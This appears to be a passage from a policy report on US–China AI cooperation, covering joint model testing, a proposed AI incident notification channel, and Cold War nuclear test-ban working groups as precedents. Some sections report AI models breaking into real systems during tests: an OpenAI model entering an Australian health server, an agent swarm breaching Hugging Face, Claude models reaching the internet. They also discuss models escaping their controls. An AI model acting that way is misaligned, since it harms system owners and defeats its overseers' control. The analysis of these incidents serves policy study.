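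Joint testing has gone furthest among governments that already trust each other. American and British testers examined OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in December 2024. The international network of AI safety institutes ran a pilot exercise using test software built in Britain and Singapore, and a later exercise covered ten languages, including Mandarin, though China was not a member. These exercises show that government testers can agree on common methods, but they provide little evidence about whether rivals could do the same. Agreement takes some effort even among partners, because small changes in wording or settings alter a model's score. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and described its work as measurement, evaluation and science, which might make it easier for a Chinese institute to take part.

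The evidence is strongest for the early steps of the argument. Unofficial talks have produced a common vocabulary and a rough list of shared dangers, and have maintained personal ties. Comparable tests exist mainly among American partners. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Anthropic reached similar results separately. No public evidence shows that a jointly developed test has changed what either president was willing to promise.

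An official group could do better because its members would report to people in power. According to China Daily, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, said in October that official talks matter because they give Chinese participants a "green light from the top". He would start with "selective sharing" of limited information and expand it over time, without first negotiating exactly what each side must disclose.

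### Whether easy agreements lead to harder ones

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised a problem for this kind of gradual approach in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had noticed that states keep most of their treaties and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states often keep treaties because the treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise do. Each side usually gains more by cheating on a deep agreement, so deep agreements need stronger enforcement.

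By this measure, a promise to exchange test methods is very shallow. Sheehan's version is deliberately so, since he wants each government to do only what serves its own interests. Both governments could attend every meeting for years without learning how either would behave under a limit that harmed its interests.

Attending a meeting is about as weak a signal as declaring that AI must remain under human control. Twelve meetings are not twelve separate pieces of evidence, because a government that found it useful to attend the first, perhaps to learn about American tests, would usually find the other eleven useful too. Even if they were separate, the odds used earlier for such a declaration would raise an estimate of 50% to only about 66%.

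But a working group might also change what governments want. In the harder version of the running example, racing alone is worth 5 and mutual restraint 4, so no amount of trust is enough without inspectors. Suppose the specialists persuade both governments that racing carries a one-in-four chance of an accident that leaves them with nothing. Racing alone is then worth only 3.75 on average, and racing together 1.5. An agreement without inspectors becomes possible, though it still requires a lot of trust, since restraint is the better choice only if each government thinks the other is at least about 86% likely to show restraint too.

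For this to work, each government must also know that the other has accepted the estimate, which is a reason to produce it jointly. The specialists' tests could instead show that a feared danger is small, contrary to what the working group's supporters expect, and both governments would then have less reason to hold back.

A deeper agreement may also require some shallow work first. James Andrew Lewis, an American who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at the October event that arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage, partly because negotiators lack the data for it. A group comparing tests could collect some of that data, but data alone will not provide the enforcement that Downs and his co-authors thought deep agreements need.

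That makes joint research on verification an attractive early subject. Bucknall and colleagues consider it one of the safer areas for rivals to cooperate on, and without verification the two governments could not enforce most limits on AI. American and Chinese researchers have already written about it together, in the November 2026 study of options for checking frontier AI. Most of the proposals for working groups still put testing first and say little about verification, perhaps because raising it would make a modest exchange sound like the start of an arms negotiation.

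## A channel for reporting AI incidents

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 is the first practical test of cooperation at the working level, because specialists have to settle the details before the two governments can use it. It limits neither country's AI, so it appeals even to some people who oppose negotiated limits. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, advises Washington to talk but sign nothing. Its *AI Dialogue with China* lists crisis channels among the goals that would not constrain American developers.

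American officials have explained the channel's purpose only in general terms. Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that Bessent first proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. By November, according to EconoTimes, he was describing a direct way for either government to quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) imagines one case that this wording would leave out, in which China learns that a third country's AI is trying to get into critical infrastructure and has minutes to reach Washington.

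The Shenzhen meeting in November did not publicly settle who will staff the channel, which incidents the governments must report or what the recipient of a report should do. The Chinese readout, published by Xinhua, doesn't mention the channel. Trump told NBC that "at least minimum guardrails" would be good but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

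### Why some lines got used

The United States has set up emergency lines with both Moscow and Beijing, and the Moscow lines have worked much better.

| Line | Everyday traffic | Duty to send a message | Record in a crisis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | Hourly tests | None at first; nuclear accidents from 1971 | Leaders used it in the Six-Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
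| Nuclear risk reduction centres, agreed 1987 | Notices of missile launches and treaty matters | Yes, under several agreements | Russia said it would keep sending launch notices after it suspended the New START treaty in 2023 |
| Beijing–Washington hotline, 1998 | Little that is public | None | American calls went unanswered in 2001 |
| US–China defence telephone link, 2008 | Occasional calls, with 48 hours' notice | None that binds | Reportedly eased Chinese fears of an attack in 2020; dormant in 2022 and 2023 |

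Ruhl recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its urgent messages to a telegraph company's runner and could only hope he would deliver them without delay. The hotline replaced the runner with teleprinters. Each side wrote in its own language so that translators could work from text rather than speech. On 8 June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake, and President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that aircraft leaving an American carrier were going only to investigate. Premier Alexei Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. Soviet forces could see the aircraft for themselves, and Johnson's message explained the flights before they had to guess the purpose.

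The accidents agreement of 1971 required the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also had to announce missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction. Ruhl proposes an AI version, which could include notice of major training runs and new military systems that use AI.

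The risk reduction centres opened in 1988. Duty officers staff them around the clock and exchange notices, nearly all of them routine, in standard formats. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to also use the centres for questions about cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Russia against interfering in the American election.

Crisis calls to China have rarely failed because of the equipment. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a provisional design by Karson and Koh of IAPS, reports that calls on the hotline went unanswered after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001. Perhaps nobody on duty had permission to answer before China's leaders had settled their position. In February 2023 the silence was clearly deliberate. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's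 defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, and his ministry said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

The hotlines that worked had regular traffic, rules that required certain messages, and officers who could send and receive them without asking a minister. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments should start talking regularly before an emergency. But Washington and Moscow also shared a fear that a misunderstanding could start a nuclear war within the hour. Beijing has used silence to show displeasure, and some Chinese strategists think reliable hotlines would only make it safer for the United States to patrol near China's coast. Most crisis messages are classified, so it is also hard to judge how much any hotline has achieved.

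An AI channel could avoid part of this problem by carrying written notices rather than calls. A call conveys nothing if nobody answers, but a duty officer can read a notice and pass it to engineers while the leadership is still deciding whether to reply.

### Decisions for technical staff

Detection depends largely on companies, because a developer usually knows what its model did long before its government does. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) says that Washington floated asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system lacked any role for the private sector. The two countries also set different reporting deadlines. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident,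 or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and an intrusion that hurt nobody might not count. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious cyber incident. A Chinese ministry could therefore be investigating a break-in well before any American official had heard of it. Technical staff would have to decide which incidents a developer must report to its government, and how quickly.

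They would then need a threshold for notifying the other government. Karson and Koh define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs "an urgent large-scale response". This excludes slow problems, such as a model getting worse over time, and prevents a flood of trivial notices. But their definition is based on harm, whereas the test in the 1971 agreement was whether an event could start a war. A harmless intrusion into a military hospital's records could fall below Karson and Koh's threshold and still cause a dangerous misunderstanding. Two grades of notice might work better, with an urgent one for anything the other side could mistake for an attack and a monthly list of lesser events, which would also keep the line in regular use.

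A message must contain enough detail for the recipient to recognise and stop the incident, but not enough to cause another. Karson and Koh would restrict the channel to technical facts, excluding intelligence and arguments about blame. They suggest basing a standard form on existing ones, such as the reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Numbered categories would also let an American official report an "SI incident" and a Chinese official read about an "AI incident" without arguing over the name. Staff would have to decide which fields are compulsory.

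Authentication matters because a forged notice could do great damage, for instance by telling a power company to install malicious software disguised as a patch. For the 1963 hotline, the American and Soviet governments each delivered coding tapes to the other through their embassies, so neither had to reveal its own ciphers. A modern channel could use digital signatures, which a sender makes with a secret key and a recipient checks with a matching public key. Officials could exchange the public keys in person. Choosing the algorithm is harder, because each government may suspect that the other knows a flaw in the standard it recommends. They could sign every message twice, once with an American algorithm and once with a Chinese one, so that a forger would have to break both.

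The main choice about replies is whether to separate acknowledging a notice from answering it. A duty officer could confirm within an hour that the notice had arrived and that someone qualified was reading it, without committing the government to anything. A substantive answer might take days and need a minister's approval. If the rules required both at once, the sender would probably get no reply.

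Staff would also have to decide who may ask for more evidence afterwards and when a case is closed. IAPS wants joint reviews after incidents, as part of a standing dialogue modelled on regular US–China talks about encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. Reviews would let the specialists correct the form and the threshold using real cases. An incident involving a military drone might not reach them, because in September the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Someone has to decide which channel would handle such a case.

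### If the Australian server had been Chinese

During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Other tests went wrong in similar ways that summer. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents, according to Lim and Kok. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. Its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access.

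Australia is an American ally, but suppose the server had belonged to a Chinese provincial health authority. The authority would see from its logs that rented American computers had sent requests faster than a person could type and had reached pages outsiders should not see. It would not know why. OpenAI would have the model's instructions and a record of its commands, which would explain a great deal, but its staff might not read them for days. The American government might know nothing about the incident during that time.

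Chinese investigators would have good reasons to suspect espionage. Intelligence agencies value health data, often work through rented computers, and might prepare a cover story like "our test got out of control." Beijing could publicly accuse Washington, or break into OpenAI's network to find out what had happened, which OpenAI would take for an attack.

A general assurance that the intrusion was an accident would do little to change their minds. The notice would need details they could compare with their own evidence.

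| What the notice would say | How Chinese investigators could check it |
| --- | --- |
| Internet addresses and accounts the model used, with times | Match them to the server's logs |
| Pages it opened and files it copied | Compare them with records of what left the system |
| When OpenAI stopped the model | Watch for further traffic |
| The model's task, and how it got out of the test | Ask for part of the command record |
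| What OpenAI did with any copied data | No reliable check |

A hypothetical example shows why the details matter. Suppose investigators initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely. Washington would send a prompt, detailed notice 70% of the time after a real accident, but only 10% of the time after an attack, because the details would expose addresses and accounts that its spies wanted to keep using. Receiving such a notice should then raise the estimated chance of an accident from 50% to about 88%. If an innocent government would send a vague assurance 70% of the time and an attacker 50%, that assurance should raise the estimate to only 58%.

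With the same numbers, hearing nothing should lower the chance of an accident to 25%. A working channel therefore makes silence look more suspicious, even if OpenAI simply hasn't noticed what its model did. One remedy would be to send a short notice as soon as anyone suspects a problem and add the details later. The Chinese side could also use the channel to ask about an intrusion before accusing anyone. Developers could also give advance notice, as countries do for missile launches, by registering the addresses they use for hacking tests. A duty officer could then recognise a stray model within minutes, although a spy agency might hide its own work among the registered addresses.

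The notice would have to leave out some details. If the model got in through an unknown flaw in widely used software, describing the flaw would let the health authority fix it but would also give Chinese intelligence a way into every other system running the software. OpenAI could tell the software's maker about the flaw first and, in the meantime, tell China only which machine to disconnect.

### Admitting fault and exposing weakness

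A government that sends a notice admits that one of its companies lost control of a model. The other side could demand compensation or use the admission in its propaganda, and it would learn something about what the model can do and how the developer's safeguards failed. The recipient also takes a risk, because a detailed reply shows how well it can detect intruders.

The Soviet Union faced a similar choice twice in 1986. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April, it said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. In October, a fire broke out on a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles near Bermuda, and Gorbachev promptly told President Reagan that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or an accidental launch. The fire also exposed a serious weakness, but American forces would have noticed a burning submarine anyway,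 and the Soviet government had recently learned how damaging silence could be.

The same reasoning suggests which AI incidents governments would report. Suppose being caught hiding an incident would hurt a government four times as much as the embarrassment of reporting it. Reporting is then the better choice if the other side has more than a one-in-four chance of finding out. That chance is often high when a model breaks into a foreign network, because it leaves traces there. It is much lower when a model escapes its controls inside its developer's own data centre, so neither government would be likely to report it. The channel would therefore help prevent misunderstandings but give a poor picture of how often developers lose control of their models.

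The two governments could make notices less risky to send by agreeing to keep them confidential and not to treat them as admissions of legal liability. Karson and Koh would also make them voluntary. That makes the channel easier to accept, but a government could then stay silent without breaking a promise. The 1971 agreement suggests that Washington and Beijing should require notices in at least a few of the most dangerous cases.

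### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had, while testing unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. Britain's cybersecurity agency said that the United States had briefed it. There is no public evidence that anyone warned China, though someone may have done so privately.

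This was not an incident by Karson and Koh's definition, because nothing had malfunctioned and no emergency had begun, but it still directly affects Chinese security. Chinese banks and government offices use international algorithms as well as national ones such as SM2, and their officials cannot tell from the announcement which of these algorithms are at risk. The officials also know that the NSA, which breaks foreign codes, probably learned of the weaknesses before they did.

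Naming the algorithms to Beijing could have helped its codebreakers work out the attack before other countries replaced those algorithms. American officials could have sent Chinese officials a narrower notice a few days before the announcement, confirming that the discovery was real and listing the newer standards it did not affect. This would have revealed little, because the companies soon made most of that information public. Before American officials could send such a notice through the channel, the two governments would have to decide whether the channel covers dangerous discoveries as well as accidents.

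## What earlier technical working groups achieved

Supporters of technical working groups often point to the Cold War. MacCarthy and Schonander cite American and Soviet cooperation on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and exchanges of missile data as an instructive but imperfect precedent for AI. The longest-running example is the effort to ban nuclear tests. Between 1958 and 1996, scientists from rival countries worked on how to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and governments then adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests.

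Technical work that precedes a treaty may have contributed little to it, because leaders may have changed their minds for other reasons. American and Chinese specialists have also held technical exchanges since the 1990s, but these fared much worse.

### The Geneva experts of 1958

In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists agree on how to monitor a nuclear test ban before diplomats negotiated one. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had dismissed such talks as a delaying tactic and doubted that experts could solve a political problem, but accepted a month later. A history from the National Academies adds that Eisenhower took the advice of his new science committee against the positions of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission.

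Scientists from eight countries held 30 sessions in July and August 1958. They agreed that instruments could readily detect explosions in the air and the sea from sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. Tests deep underground were harder to detect because the debris stays in the rock and only the shaking reaches distant instruments. The experts had records from only one such test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion in Nevada in 1957. They still agreed that a network of about 170 monitoring posts would be "workable and effective", within limits they described. Negotiations on a test ban opened on 31 October.

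That same month the United States held a test series called Hardtack II, which gave seismologists useful records of five more underground explosions. Their analysis suggested that small explosions would be much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. American negotiators presented the analysis in early January 1959, about five months after the experts had finished.

The new data were better, but they were also politically convenient for the United States. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that James Fisk, who had led the American scientists, told officials that the Hardtack data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's. In the same meeting, an official argued that the United States would look far better if the talks broke down over monitoring than over their link to wider disarmament.

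The Soviet government refused for months to consider the new data. When the scientists met again in November 1959, they disagreed about nearly everything, including the quality of the American seismographs. They mainly disputed how strongly an explosion shakes the ground. The Americans fitted the magnitudes (M) of the new explosions with the formula M = 3.65 + log Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is base ten. The Soviet scientists left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some magnitudes and got M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y.

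The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons, but for a one-kiloton test the American one gives 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so this half-point difference greatly changed the estimated number of earthquakes at least as strong as a one-kiloton test. The Americans expected 25,000 a year, while the Soviet scientists eventually put the number at 3,000. The two sides had agreed on 10,000 the year before.

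Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, but this doesn't prove that they argued in bad faith. Hans Bethe, an American physicist who favoured arms control, defended the theory that setting off a bomb inside a huge cavern would reduce the shaking of the ground by a factor of up to 300, even though this theory made a ban harder to reach. The evidence was thin enough for honest people to read it either way, and each delegation had a reason to prefer one reading.

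The experts' report led directly to negotiations, because Eisenhower had made technical agreement a condition for them, but it didn't lead to a full ban. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had given the American and Soviet leaders a stronger reason to agree, their countries and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, the only kind whose detection the scientists still disagreed about. Richards and Zavales write in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that all the most important technical issues had become apparent by then. Governments took another 33 years to adopt a ban on underground tests, so something other than technical ignorance must have caused much of the delay.

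The 170 posts were never built, but they would probably have worked better than the experts expected. In *The GSE Story*, Console (2025) compares them with later networks and concludes that they could have monitored events one magnitude unit weaker. By the American formula, this corresponds to explosions with a tenth of the yield.

### Twenty years of practice on earthquakes

The most successful of these bodies was the Group of Scientific Experts. Rodolfo Console, an Italian seismologist who belonged to it, traces it to two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, who left a meeting in Geneva in July 1973 convinced that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate. Sweden formally proposed one in 1976 at the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the multilateral negotiating body in Geneva, which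 created the group on 22 July that year.

Specialists from 27 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, took part in the first four sessions, and a Chinese expert had joined them by 1986. Their task was to design a worldwide network of seismic stations, a way to send the data promptly, and centres to analyse it, while the question of whether to ban tests remained with diplomats.

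The group could rehearse without anyone exploding a bomb, because earthquakes supplied a steady stream of signals that no government had reason to hide. It held three large trials:

| Trial | What participants exchanged | Where they analysed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1984 | Short descriptions of each signal, such as arrival time and strength, sent mainly over the telex network for weather reports | Up to four experimental centres |
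| 1991 | The same, plus full recordings of the ground's motion, sent over high-speed links | Centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1995–2000 | Continuous data from a prototype of the final network, with over 50 countries taking part | One centre in Arlington, which listed 99,212 events |

The political decision came in December 1993, when the UN General Assembly unanimously supported negotiations on a complete ban. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) records that talks began the next month and reproduces the negotiators' mandate, which included taking the group's work into account. The negotiators adopted a seismic network based on the group's design, and by 2002 the Arlington centre had handed its software to the treaty's organisation in Vienna.

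The group had existed for more than seventeen years when governments acted in 1993, so its technical progress alone can't explain the timing. The group's largest trial began a year after the negotiations opened. The end of the Cold War is a better explanation. The Soviet Union stopped testing in October 1991, France followed in April 1992, and that September the US Congress imposed a pause on US testing against President George H. W. Bush's wishes.

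Once governments wanted a treaty, however, the group probably saved them years. In 1959, negotiators had to argue about monitoring with records from six explosions. The negotiators in 1994 started with a tested monitoring design and specialists who had worked on it together, and they finished in under three years.

Even so, the Geneva negotiations ended without the unanimity they needed, and the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by a vote on 10 September 1996, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026). The United States was the first to sign it, but the Senate rejected ratification in 1999, as Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* records. As of September 2026, the treaty has still not entered into force, although its monitoring system works.

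### Foreign instruments at the test sites

While the group practised on earthquakes, the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing over a more modest agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both governments said they were observing it, but the US Senate hadn't ratified it, and from 1981 Washington repeatedly accused Moscow of likely violations.

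van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, trace the accusation largely to a difference in geology. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the shaking from an explosion, while the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets more of it through. A formula based on Nevada therefore overestimates Soviet tests. The American government had seen this error in its own data. When it applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska, it got 300 kilotons. In 1977 its scientific reviewers recommended a correction for Soviet tests, but one only about half as large as the data suggested, because they wanted to be sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. Some legal tests then looked like violations.

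The two sides could have reduced the remaining uncertainty by combining several kinds of seismic wave. Combining Z independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of K, gives an estimate accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√Z). American officials described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, a figure based on one kind of wave. Using three kinds would have reduced it to about 1.5, but the best measurements required stations inside the Soviet Union.

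On 28 May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three monitoring stations around each country's main nuclear test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes the agreement, whose declared purpose was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. American and Soviet scientists had the stations in Kazakhstan running in the summer of 1986. Cochran, who negotiated the project for the American side, describes it in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987).

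Only the American side of the project was private. The Soviet Communist Party's leadership considered instructions that put the Academy's vice-president in charge and arranged publicity in *Pravda* and on television. Moscow had stopped testing in August 1985, and the stations served its campaign to get Washington to do the same.

The stations did not change American policy. The Reagan administration refused to join the Soviet pause in testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its tests in February 1987. When members of Congress proposed 12 official stations that July, the White House rejected them while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. But the stations showed that Moscow would accept foreign instruments near its most secret sites. From 1988, a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey built a larger network in the Soviet Union with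 the Soviet Academy.

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and engineers estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, both governments sent senior specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva in 1987 to help diplomats settle the dispute over methods. They proposed trying the methods on real explosions. A White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) dates the political agreement to the Washington summit that December.

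American and Soviet teams jointly measured a nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Nevada results were awkward for Washington because CORRTEX reportedly put the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while distant Soviet seismographs put it at 140. Both readings were within the expected error. After the second test, the White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective. The two governments then agreed on verification rules, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990.

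The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* credits the experiment with making the treaty's ratification possible. Van der Vink and Paine are much less impressed, since both countries had said they had been observing the limit since 1976. They quote a former Reagan official who wrote that some colleagues liked CORRTEX because it was useless against secret tests, and time spent on it would therefore delay a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine both had a stake in the question, as Paine worked for the organisation that set up the private stations and van der Vink for the university consortium that succeeded it.

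Both accounts are plausible. The experiment is the clearest case of technical work leading to a political decision, because the leaders had asked a narrow question that the specialists could answer within a year. But the agreement was shallow by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's measure, because it mainly confirmed a limit that both sides already claimed to observe.

### American and Chinese nuclear laboratories

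The closest American–Chinese equivalent began in the same laboratories. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in the cooperation, recounts its history in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026).

The exchanges between U.S. and Chinese weapons laboratories grew out of visits that began in 1978. In July 1994, a State Department official asked the Energy Department to set up scientific contacts between the laboratories, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998).

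Hecker wanted to begin with basic science and build up to the safety of nuclear weapons. The State Department limited the work to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material.

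By then a House committee under Christopher Cox was investigating how China had acquired American missile and space technology, and it soon extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *China* summarises the committee's public report of 25 May 1999, which found that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* argues that contacts between weapons scientists had been under elaborate controls from the start, contrary to what had been suggested. An expert panel that reviewed the evidence for the intelligence agencies agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage. It also pointed to the potential value of scientific contacts, but the exchanges still stopped.

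The cooperation never properly resumed. Around 2004 the Chinese general in charge of the programme asked for a letter stating that it had been legal and mutually beneficial. The head of the American nuclear security agency could get his colleagues to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Hecker learned that the Cox report had humiliated China's weapons scientists at home, where many people came to believe they had merely copied American designs.

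No arms control decision followed from the exchanges. China signed the test ban in 1996, but its scientists had told Hecker in 1994 that it would do so after a few more tests. One of those tests took place that October while he was visiting the laboratory responsible for it, and his hosts, though friendly and candid, kept it secret from him.

The practical results were better, mostly on the civilian side. American laboratories later helped China secure radioactive materials near the 2008 Olympic venues and set up a national training centre for nuclear security. Hecker also continued unofficial workshops with Chinese weapons scientists through Stanford University.

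He believes Chinese scientists wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than they wanted particular secrets. He sees this as a reason to cooperate, but a sceptic could see it as a reason not to, because China went on to build a modern weapons laboratory on a similar model. The same worry applies to AI, where an exchange could teach a rival how to organise a good testing team without revealing any tests.

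### Suspensions over hacking and Taiwan

The 2013 cyber working group lasted a much shorter time. *US seeks resumption of cyber talks with China* (Pennington, 2014) reports that Washington regarded its creation as a diplomatic coup. On 19 May 2014, the US Justice Department announced charges against five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies. These were the department's first charges against hackers working for a state, according to *Indictment of PLA officers* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2014).

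China suspended the group the same day. China Daily's *China suspends cyber working group activities with US to protest cyber theft* (2014) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry blamed an American "lack of sincerity". Wider cooperation against cybercrime also stopped, and a senior American official saw no decline in Chinese hacking, according to South China Morning Post's *China cyber crime cooperation stalls after US hacking charges*. The two presidents reached an agreement on commercial hacking in 2015, but they did so through senior envoys while the group was suspended.

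The American prosecutors had their own reasons to bring the case, and dropping it to protect the talks would have meant tolerating the behaviour the talks were supposed to stop. An AI group could face the same problem if American prosecutors charged employees of a Chinese developer with distillation.

Disputes over Taiwan have stopped talks between the United States and China on unrelated subjects. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited the island, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other fields, including climate change and illegal drugs. One of the cancelled meetings concerned safety at sea, under a 1998 agreement. Climate talks resumed within months, after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November. The military talks resumed only in 2024, after the Woodside summit.

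In July 2024 China suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two sides had held only one round, in November 2023, so Beijing gave up little by stopping the talks.

Suspending talks sends a stronger message when the other side values them. This is a problem for supporters of working groups, because the more Washington praises a group, the more Beijing can gain by withholding participation.

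### What the successful groups had in common

The table compares the cases on four conditions that might explain their results.

| Case | Approval from the top | Measurable task | Protection from other disputes | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva experts, 1958 | Yes, over objections from American agencies | Yes, but with data from one explosion | Weak | Two months of talks; new data within five more |
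| Group of Scientific Experts | Yes, through a multilateral mandate | Yes: detect and locate earthquakes | Strong | 20 years to the treaty |
| Private seismic stations | Soviet side only | Yes: record ground motion | Moderate | About three months to the first stations |
| Joint Verification Experiment | Yes, from both leaders | Yes: estimate yield in kilotons | Moderate, as relations were improving | Nine months to the second test; under three years to ratification |
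| US–China laboratories | Yes, but below the leaders on the American side | Partly: protect nuclear material | Weak | About five years before it stopped |
| US–China cyber group | Yes | None made public | None | About one year before it stopped |
| Talks China halted in 2022 | Yes | Varied | None | Up to 24 years before they stopped |
| Arms control talks halted in 2024 | Yes | None made public | None | Eight months before they stopped |

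Official work probably needed approval from senior leaders, but nearly every group had that at the start, so it doesn't explain why some succeeded and others failed. Whether a group had a measurable task explains more. Seismologists could compare measurements and find out who was wrong, whereas officials discussing acceptable behaviour in cyberspace could only restate their positions. The Geneva experts also had a measurable task, but they failed because they agreed on an answer before they had enough data.

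The earlier efforts differed most clearly in how well they were protected from other disputes. The Group of Scientific Experts kept meeting through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the tense years that followed. It had members from many countries and a Swedish chairman, so neither Washington nor Moscow could have ended it alone. Most of its work also took place in national institutes between sessions. By contrast, a bilateral plan in the same field, for an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, did not survive. The United States proposed it in 1979 and Moscow agreed, but Washington then withheld the equipment under the technology controls it imposed over Afghanistan.

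Whether relations between the two countries were already improving or worsening could explain much of the pattern. American–Soviet relations were improving in the late 1980s, while American–Chinese relations were mostly getting worse after 2012. Eight cases are too few to rule out this explanation.

The choice of cases also makes working groups look more effective than they are. Historians write about the Group of Scientific Experts because a treaty followed, but few people write about committees that met for years and dissolved without a result. Suppose 10 of every 100 working groups precede a treaty. If later writers describe 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90, readers will find 17 groups in the literature, and nearly half will look successful. The failures described here are also conspicuous ones, which ended in a scandal or an announcement. The lessons from groups that faded away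 may be different.

Much of the history also comes from participants such as Console, Hecker and Cochran, who describe work they helped to lead or carry out. They know details that nobody else does, but people who have spent years on a project are rarely the best judges of what would have happened without it.

### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Trump and Xi have approved an AI dialogue, so a technical group would begin with the same authority as most of the earlier ones. But the governments that negotiated over nuclear tests controlled the weapons laboratories and could send their specialists to Geneva. Much of the expertise on frontier AI is in private companies. Washington can't easily order Anthropic or OpenAI to lend engineers to a group that includes their competitors, so the group would need the companies' consent as well as the president's.

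The private seismic stations of 1986 suggest that outsiders can sometimes move faster than governments. However, the American organisation behind them had no product to protect, and a seismometer in Nevada reveals little about how to design a bomb. An AI developer, by contrast, would risk its own secrets. Universities and non-profit testers are closer to the 1986 example, though Chinese scientists could still take part only if Beijing allowed it.

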